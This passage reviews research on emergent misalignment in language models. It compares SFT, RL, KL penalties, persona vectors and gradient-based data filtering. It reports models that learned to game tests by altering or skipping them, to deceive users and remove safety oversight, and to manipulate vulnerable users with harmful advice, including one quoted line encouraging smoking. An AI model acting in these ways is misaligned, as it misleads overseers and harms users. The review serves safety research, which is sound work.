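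The amount of training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested models at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and found that emergent misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early eliminated it while preserving an average of 93% of task performance. In a further test on medical data, early stopping prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. These results match what the amount view predicts within a single method and dataset. They also suggest that two methods could look very different if researchers tested one just before misalignment appeared and the other just after.

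The form of the data has a separate effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified human-written documents associated with misaligned characters. Fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers derived from their content reliably caused emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not.

The OpenAI researchers had also found little emergent misalignment from human-written data. Some of it made GPT-4o give both incoherent and harmful answers, but mistakes in the data barely affected how often this happened. Both problems shrank when GPT-4o first lightly rewrote the examples, bringing them closer to what it would naturally write. This supports the idea that familiar data does less damage. But Vetter and colleagues found that turning harmful content into the question-and-answer form that chat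 models use made it more dangerous, so the idea has limits.

### Cheating learned by SFT and by RL

*Persona Features* also contains one of the closest comparisons of SFT and RL for reward hacking. For SFT, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial answers that cheated on programming tests by changing the tests, skipping them or writing in the expected results. For RL, they trained a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family with a grader that did not detect when the model altered the tests. By the end of training, the model tried to cheat about 80% of the time.

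Each model's baseline was a version that had not learned to cheat. For GPT-4o, this was a copy trained on honest answers. For o3-mini, it was a copy trained on the same tasks and for the same number of steps as the cheating model, but with a stricter grader.

| Test | GPT-4o, SFT on cheating | o3-mini, RL that rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious answers to unrelated questions | 0% | 0% |
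| Confident answers that required tools the model lacked | More than the honest version | More than the honest version |
| Removing safety oversight to reach a goal | More than the honest version | More than the honest version |
| Inventing facts about events after its training data ended | More than the honest version | No clear increase |

Cheating spread to other forms of deception under both methods, which counts against the claim that only RL causes this spread. Neither method produced the openly malicious answers that training on bad advice did. The experiment cannot show which method spreads cheating more, because the models, the training data and the amount of optimization all differed.

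Deception and sabotage of oversight increased during RL under the weak grader and decreased under the strict one. The algorithm, tasks and number of steps were the same, so what the grader rewarded determined the direction of the change. The researchers did not report KL divergence, so the cheating model may have moved further from its starting point than the honest one, but distance alone would not explain why the honest model improved.

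In another experiment, the researchers used RL to reward o3-mini for wrong answers in programming, health, law or car maintenance. The models became more misaligned and less coherent as training continued. In some of their written reasoning, they adopted a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". RL gave the models only a score for each answer, which contains far less information than a full example to imitate. The researchers therefore concluded that broad misalignment must be easy for a model to learn, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

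They looked for that representation in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. This suggests why several training methods can have the same effect. Training on examples and training on scores can both make a particular piece of bad advice more likely by strengthening a character who gives bad advice, and that character also behaves badly in other situations.

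SFT and RL differed in how much safety training affected the results. Under RL, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version, while GPT-4o became about equally misaligned under SFT with or without safety training. This fits the argument that RL depends more on what a model already does. However, the researchers tested SFT and RL on different models, so they did not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

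Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied RL in more realistic conditions in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). According to the summary in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, reward hacking in the company's production training environments led to misalignment on both safety tests and realistic agentic tasks. More varied safety training was one of several remedies that worked.

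*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment clearly increased when models began to hack, but not in training runs where the model never learned to hack. The hacking, or something that came with it, was therefore a more likely cause than the training in general.

### Asking for the hack

MacDiarmid and colleagues also identified inoculation prompting as a remedy. Developers change the training prompts to request or permit the unwanted behavior, then use the model without that request. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) give the example of training a model on code that passes a few known tests but fails on other inputs. With inoculation, developers request a program that works only on those tests, instead of the working program they would ordinarily request.

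Wichers and colleagues tried this with SFT in four settings. The models learned less of the unwanted behavior but still learned most of the useful abilities from the data. Prompts that elicited the behavior more strongly before training also reduced it more when used during training.

A made-up example shows one possible reason. Suppose a model cheats on tests in 2% of its answers to ordinary requests and in 90% of its answers to requests for cheating. Training it to cheat every time would move it 3.9 nats on the ordinary requests, but only 0.11 nats on the requests for cheating. In the second case the model already cheats in most of its answers, so training may change its behavior elsewhere less.

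*Shallow Beliefs* tested inoculation on models that learned to hack during training. Some of its prompts presented hacking as compatible with being a well-aligned model. Models trained with these prompts scored lower on misalignment than other models that hacked, and about the same as models that never learned to hack. So hacking can continue without leading to broader misbehavior.

The choice of algorithm does not easily explain the effect of inoculation, which changes only the prompt. Proxy reward is also a poor guide to how far hacking will spread, since an inoculated model can keep earning reward from hacks without becoming broadly misaligned. Safety failures could still follow the amount of optimization if that amount is measured by KL divergence instead. An inoculated model may hack just as often during training as one trained without inoculation, but its outputs on ordinary prompts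 may change much less. Researchers could check this by measuring the KL divergence of both models on the same ordinary prompts.

A simpler explanation is that what is trained matters. A model that writes code to cheat on a test is obeying the user if they asked for it, but deceiving them if they wanted a working program. Training on the same code can therefore strengthen either obedience or deception, depending on the prompt.

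Another experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* complicates that explanation. Before a model learned to hack, the researchers trained it on synthetic documents meant to convince it that reward hacking is compatible with good behavior. The model then expressed this belief much more often than the original model, even in debates and under adversarial prompts, and described its own hacks more favorably. Yet the documents did not protect it against emergent misalignment. Either the belief was too shallow to affect what the model learned from hacking, or inoculation works mainly by changing the prompt during training, as in the example with KL divergence.

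Inoculation may also hide some misalignment instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave emergent misalignment that appears only when the context contains certain triggers. A model could pass tests with ordinary prompts, then misbehave when a prompt resembles the ones used in training. Low misalignment scores on a standard test are therefore weaker evidence of alignment for an inoculated model than for one that never learned to hack.

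### Feedback from users who reward bad advice

The clearest disagreement about algorithms concerns models that learn from user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. Some users were "gameable", meaning a harmful answer could win their approval. For example, a user who wanted an excuse to drink might rate a therapy chatbot highly for encouraging it.

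Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. The training method was Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which resembles DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs of answers. In each round, the current model held 160 conversations, and KTO trained it on the ten with the best feedback and the ten with the worst.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use, and a booking assistant lied about failed bookings. Even when only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users were gameable, it learned to recognize them and gave harmful advice only to them.

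Selecting extreme conversations can give a small group of users a lot of influence. If 2% of users are gameable, about three of the 160 conversations involve them. If those three receive the highest ratings, 2% of the users supply 30% of the positive examples.

Behavior the models learned in one setting consistently spread to similar ones, such as from one kind of harmful habit to another, and often to quite different tasks. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect this behavior. Adding safety data improved the scores on those tests but did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

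Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better but had side effects. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking. So removing bad examples can lead a model to a subtler hack if the feedback still rewards one.

Williams and colleagues expected any effective optimizer to produce manipulation because they attributed it to the feedback. Their early runs with expert iteration, which trained only on the best conversations, gave similar results, though the models learned more slowly and less reliably. This is useful evidence that KTO was not the cause, but the runs were preliminary and lacked a matched comparison.

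In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Leon Eshuijs, Shihan Wang and Antske Fokkens argue that the algorithm does matter. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on adapted versions of three of the tasks. Half the users in each task were gameable. A separate model judged how much more harmful the answers to gameable users were than those to other users.

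GRPO did not prevent harmful behavior. One Llama model told a user who was considering smoking to stay thin, "I think you'd be a fool not to try". The effect of model size depended on the task:

| Task | Rank correlation between model size and exploitation of gameable users |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| Advice about trying something harmful for the first time | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

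In the advice task, telling the model that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit signs that a situation calls for care, but they are also better at noticing which users want approval.

To find out what protected the larger therapy chatbots, Eshuijs and colleagues trained the base versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, which had no safety training. Both learned to exploit gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size exploited them little or not at all. This is direct evidence that safety training can provide a "safety buffer" under RL, although the chat models also had other chat training that the base models lacked.

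The buffer was not visible before training. Qwen chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measurable exploitation in the therapy task. The 4-billion-parameter model still showed none for the first half of training, then became worse than the two smaller models. Safe-looking early samples therefore do not guarantee that a model will remain safe under RL.

Eshuijs and colleagues also claim that other training methods bypass the buffer. Their example is KTO, which can select a rare harmful answer if it scores well among 160 conversations. GRPO compares only a few answers to the same prompt, so they argue that it can reinforce only what the model generates consistently. But they inferred this contrast rather than testing it, since they trained every model with GRPO. The earlier KTO experiments also used different proportions of gameable users and a different training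 length. Both methods trained on fresh answers from the current model, so the contrast is not between on-policy and fixed data.

GRPO may also be able to pick up rare answers. Each GRPO run generated five answers to each of 600 prompts, and half of the prompts came from gameable users, who therefore received 1,500 answers. A harmful answer with a probability of one in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of appearing at least once among those 1,500. One round of KTO with 160 conversations would have only a 15% chance of producing it, even if every user were gameable.

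GRPO could also reinforce that answer strongly, even if such answers are rare. If four answers to a prompt receive the same reward and the fifth receives slightly more, standard GRPO places the fifth two standard deviations above the group's average, however small its lead. KTO would select it only if it ranked among the ten best of all 160 answers. Still, one strong update may not be enough to make a behavior common.

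The amount of optimization could also explain the contrast. Williams and colleagues trained until the reward stopped rising, while Eshuijs and colleagues stopped after 300 steps. Both teams used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so researchers could test this explanation by training that model with KTO and GRPO on the same users and comparing checkpoints at equal KL divergence, with the divergence measured separately for gameable and other users.

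## Whether the direction of a change predicts safety better than its size

If what a model is trained to do matters most, the direction in which training changes the model should predict its safety better than the size of the change does. Developers would benefit most from a direction they could measure before training, or early enough to adjust the training. A direction found only after a model has failed may explain the failure but cannot prevent it.

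### How size and direction combine

Suppose training changes the probability of each answer slightly:

policy(y) = reference(y) × [1 + ε × s(y)]

The function s(y) is positive for answers that gain probability and negative for answers that lose it, and it averages zero over the reference model's answers. The number ε sets the size of the change. Let f(y) be a safety score, such as 1 for refusing a harmful request and 0 for complying. The average safety score then changes by ε times the covariance of s and f, while the KL divergence is about ε² times half the variance of s. Doubling a small step therefore doubles the change in safety but quadruples the KL divergence. Combining the two expressions gives

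change in safety ≈ √(2 × KL) × SD(f) × correlation(s, f)

where SD(f) is the standard deviation of the safety score over the reference model's answers. The first two factors set the largest possible change. The correlation, which lies between −1 and 1, determines where in that range the model lands.

For a model that refuses 90% of the time, SD(f) is 0.3, so a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can raise or lower its refusal rate by up to about 4.2 percentage points. The rate falls by the full 4.2 points if the correlation is −1, but by only 0.4 if it is −0.1. Producing the same small change takes 100 times as much KL divergence in a direction with a correlation of 0.1 as in one with a correlation of 1. The approximation is less accurate for rare behaviors. For a behavior that starts at 0.1%, the approximate limit after 0.01 nats is 0.55%, while the exact limit is 0.8%.

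For ideal RL with a strong KL penalty, s is proportional to the proxy reward minus its average. Researchers could therefore estimate the correlation before training by scoring a sample of the reference model's answers for both reward and safety. All ideal runs with the same reward share a direction and differ only in size, which is why the amount view works well for them. Real networks are less predictable because training on one prompt also changes the answers to others.

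### Persona vectors

Nobody can list all of a model's possible answers, so researchers usually look for directions in its hidden representations, or activations. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to find a direction for a trait such as malice: average the activations over answers that show the trait, then subtract the average over answers that don't. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes two ways Chen's team used these vectors. They screened training data by its projection onto a vector, meaning how far it points in the vector's direction. They also added the vector to the activations during fine-tuning, which supplied the trait artificially and reduced the training pressure to build it into the weights.

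Some of these directions exist before post-training begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from checkpoints of a base model and added them to a later, instruction-trained version. For one trait, vectors from checkpoints up to 1.25 trillion tokens had no clear effect, while those from about 3 trillion tokens onward clearly strengthened the trait. Developers could therefore extract such a vector before fine-tuning.

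But a vector may not measure the trait it is named after. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) built vectors by the same method and tested how well they sorted answers. A contemptuous answer scored higher on the impoliteness vector than a non-contemptuous one 98% of the time. The sycophancy vector distinguished answers that challenged the user from those that didn't only 57% of the time, little better than chance.

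### Small adapters that cause more misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the size and direction of a change can predict different outcomes. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, had produced it with LoRA adapters trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Drake and Eberstadt instead trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and varied the adapter's rank, which limits how many independent directions its change to the weights can have. They asked the model questions unrelated to programming. They also measured the cosine between the change in its average activations and a misalignment direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

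| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Drake and Eberstadt found that full fine-tuning changed the average activations about 1.75 times as much as the rank-1 adapter did, yet caused almost no misalignment. In this case, the direction of the change, not its size, predicted the outcome, though they measured size by activations rather than KL divergence.

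The result has limits as a prediction. Drake and Eberstadt found the misalignment direction by comparing answers from models that LoRA had already made misaligned. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model against that direction about as much as full fine-tuning on insecure code did, so the negative cosine is not specific to insecure code. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment was at most about 2% at every LoRA rank.

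They also tested whether penalizing the size of the weight change would alter the result of full fine-tuning. Misalignment stayed near 1% or below at every penalty strength, and the strongest penalty stopped the model from learning to write insecure code. But misalignment was already near zero without a penalty, so the test could not show whether limiting the size of the change prevents misalignment.

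The harmfulness of the training data also predicted safety poorly. Drake and Eberstadt had the datasets rated for explicit harmfulness, then used each one for full fine-tuning.

| Training data | Explicit harmfulness | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

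The most explicitly harmful of the three kinds of advice caused the least misalignment, although each result comes from a single run. If what is trained determines safety, developers can't judge a model's safety just by reading its training data.

### Pushing against the direction

When Drake and Eberstadt removed the misalignment direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%, so the direction contributed to the behavior. But pushing a smaller model away from the direction during the same kind of training raised its misaligned answers from 24% to 50%, averaged over three runs, while pushing along random directions caused no increase. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the push by moving the weights further toward misalignment. Chen's team pushed the other way, adding the direction during training so that the weights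 would not have to supply it.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the described persona. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

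The two experiments are compatible if training can overcome a fixed push but cannot restore a component that is removed at every step. But Nadaf's intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data, so it may have worked partly by preventing learning.

Developers would also need to know which direction to watch. Drake and Eberstadt found that the directions for their four datasets overlapped only weakly, with cosines of 0.03 to 0.27 after a correction for patterns common to all activations. Removing the insecure-code direction did not reduce the misalignment caused by the medical-advice dataset. Nadaf found much more overlap between domains, but did so by changing the system prompt rather than by comparing misaligned models.

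### What the first update reveals

Nadaf also tested whether the first update of training predicts how training will change a model. For 75 groups of prompts unrelated to the training data, Nadaf calculated how much the update would favor a misaligned answer over an aligned one. These values correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change over as many as 375 updates.

That apparently strong forecast mostly identified prompts on which the model's answers were easy to shift, not dangerous datasets. A first update on ordinary chat pushed the model slightly more toward misaligned answers than one on insecure code did. Presenting the code as educational material made this push about 7% weaker, as expected if intent matters. After training, however, the educational version turned out slightly worse, with models giving misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for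 ordinary insecure code.

### Predicting how far a behavior spreads

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) offers a clearer prediction made before training. It proposes that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every system prompt. If so, training under a prompt that evokes something close to this persona should change behavior everywhere, while training under a prompt that evokes a very different persona should have a more local effect.

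The researchers trained 120 models, using two starting models (Qwen and Llama), 15 system prompts and four behaviors: reward hacking, sycophancy, shorter reasoning and mentioning goblins. Before training, they measured how far the activations under each prompt were from those under the default prompt. After training, they measured how much more common the behavior was under the training prompt than under other prompts. The correlation between the two measurements averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

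An intervention supported the same explanation. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would under the default prompt. When they then taught it to hack under the mentor prompt, the gap in hacking between that prompt and others disappeared. Without the first stage, the gap was 18.5 percentage points. However, distance from the default persona predicts only how far a behavior will spread, not whether the behavior is harmful. Zhao and colleagues also recommend using it only to rank prompts, not to estimate exact rates.

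They used the idea to design a penalty for RL. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on programming problems whose grader accepted tests written by the model. The training prompt described the model as a programmer, while the penalty discouraged changes in the model's answers under the default prompt. The table averages the results over four system prompts, including one that forbade hacking.

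| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO | 44.0% | 50% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 38% |
| GRPO with the new penalty | 44.2% | Less than 0.1% |

The ordinary penalty prevented hacking mostly by preventing the model from learning, whereas the new penalty kept the gain in accuracy. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the gain was less than five points, and accuracy under individual prompts varied by about that much between runs.

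Both the new penalty and the ordinary one were KL penalties with a coefficient of 0.05, but the ordinary penalty restricted the model under the prompt on which it had to learn, while the new one restricted it under the default prompt. The experiment therefore shows that developers should choose carefully under which prompt to limit the model's change. It does not show that the direction of a change predicts hacking better than KL divergence under the default prompt.

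The new penalty prevented hacking even under the training prompt, where it didn't apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it made the exploit too rare for RL to sample and reinforce. They also taught hacking by SFT instead, using examples that showed the exploit. With a similar penalty, Qwen still hacked 74% of the time under the training prompt, but its rate under other prompts fell from 70% to 11%.

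### Safety training that moves further

In safety training, a larger change can make a model more robust. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, designed a version of GRPO that prepares a model for later fine-tuning. It maximizes the lowest average reward that any policy within a given KL divergence of the model could have. For small changes, this is approximately

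average reward − √(2 × KL) × SD(reward)

The second term is the largest loss the small-change formula allows, which occurs when the correlation is −1. Suppose two models have an average safety score of 0.9. If every answer from the first scores 0.9, changing how often it gives each of those answers cannot lower its average. If nine in ten of the second model's answers score 1 and the rest score 0, a later change of 0.01 nats could lower its average by about 0.04. The new method therefore penalizes low-scoring answers more heavily than GRPO does.

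Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models with GRPO and with a new method on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, tuning the KL penalty so that each model moved about 0.1 nats per token. They then fine-tuned the models on everyday requests or school mathematics. The GRPO models started with slightly higher safety scores but lost safety faster as KL divergence grew during fine-tuning. Across 48 fine-tuning settings, the Mistral model trained with the new method generally stayed safer than the GRPO version at similar KL divergence.

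This is one of the few comparisons of safety at equal KL divergence. It contradicts the simplest version of the view that safety failures follow the amount of optimization, because later training that moved the models equally far reduced their safety by different amounts. Safety still fell as KL divergence grew, whichever method had trained the model. How much the models learned from the mathematics training does not explain the difference, because the Mistral models gained about the same accuracy whichever safety training they had received.

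During safety training with their new method, Sabbaghi and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, which limits how far a model moves from the reference model. Models that moved further were safer after later fine-tuning, because a looser penalty gave training more room to find a robust policy. This held only for KL values that preserved helpfulness and the variety of the model's answers.

### Preserving the refusal direction

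If safety depended on one direction in the activations, developers could try to protect it by keeping that direction unchanged. Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in each of 13 open models, and removing it nearly eliminated refusals. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested whether keeping this direction unchanged also keeps a model safe. They trained Mistral and Llama models with LoRA on programming, German summaries and science questions, one task after another.

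Some runs also included 500 replay examples, mostly harmful requests, with the rest harmless requests that resembled them. In supervised replay, the model learned to imitate provided refusals and helpful answers. In distillation, it learned to match the original model's predictions on those examples. The table shows how often the final models complied with harmful requests and the cosine between their refusal direction and the original model's.

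| Training | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: compliance | Llama: cosine | Llama: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Both kinds of replay | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

For Mistral, training on the tasks alone and supervised replay rotated the refusal direction by similar amounts but had opposite effects on safety. Distillation preserved the direction almost perfectly, but it also preserved the original model's tendency to comply with harmful requests. Like KL divergence, the cosine with the original direction measures how much has changed, not whether the change helps the model refuse. These results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on preservation of the refusal direction than against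 using the direction of a model's change to predict safety.

Training may also change how the models refuse. Removing Llama's refusal direction eliminated 71% of its refusals after distillation, but only 6% after supervised replay. A developer who monitored only that direction would have missed most of what kept the second model safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested one layer and 60 harmful prompts, so another direction or layer could still account for the remaining refusals. Supervised replay also increased Mistral's refusals of difficult but harmless requests from 13% to 66%.

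### Tracing safety loss to training examples

Developers can also use the gradient of each training example to measure the direction in which a small update on it would push the weights. If this gradient points the same way as the gradient for an unsafe answer, training on the example should make that answer more likely, even if the example looks harmless. Luxi He and colleagues selected 100 harmless examples this way in 2024. Fine-tuning on them raised the success rate of attacks above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

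In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made the method practical for large datasets by compressing the gradients and calculating them only for a network's last four blocks. They first tested it on models that insecure code had already made misaligned. In a Mistral model, the gradients of the model's harmful answers were more similar to an insecure example's gradient than to a secure example's 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above chance. In both tests, the method explained misalignment after it had appeared, because it required the misaligned model and its harmful answers.

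Their second experiment tested a prediction made before training. They used a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to compare the gradients of 939,343 examples from the Tülu 3 training set with those of a separate collection of unsafe answers, then removed the 20% that were most similar. For comparison, they made a second version of the training set without the 20% that a language model had judged least safe from the text alone. They trained three small models on each version and attacked them with text optimized to make them comply.

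| Model | Attack success, all data | After judge filtering | After gradient filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradient filtering reduced the number of successful attacks in all three models, while removing data that looked unsafe barely helped. Capabilities mostly stayed the same, so the models had not simply learned less. The gradients came from a different model, which suggests that they captured something about the examples that is not specific to one network. However, most attacks that worked before filtering still worked afterward, so the method identified only part of the cause.

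### Prediction before training

Direction can predict safety in advance, but so far only in limited ways. The gradient-filtering experiment is the best evidence, because Reddy and colleagues chose the data before training and measured safety afterward. Persona distance also predicts how far a behavior spreads, but not whether it is harmful. Drake and Eberstadt's misalignment directions mostly explain changes that had already happened.

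These successes depended on developers knowing what to look for. Gradient filtering needs examples of unsafe answers, and a persona vector needs examples of the trait, so neither is likely to catch a failure that nobody has thought to describe. KL divergence needs no such examples, so developers can use it to detect that something has changed even when they don't know what.

None of these experiments directly compared direction and size as predictors. Researchers could do this by recording two measurements at the same early checkpoints: KL divergence on harmful prompts, and movement along a direction chosen before training. They could then test which one better predicts harmful answers at the end of new training runs. The small-change formula suggests that they will need both, because a direction shows whether safety is likely to rise or fall, but not how far the model will move.
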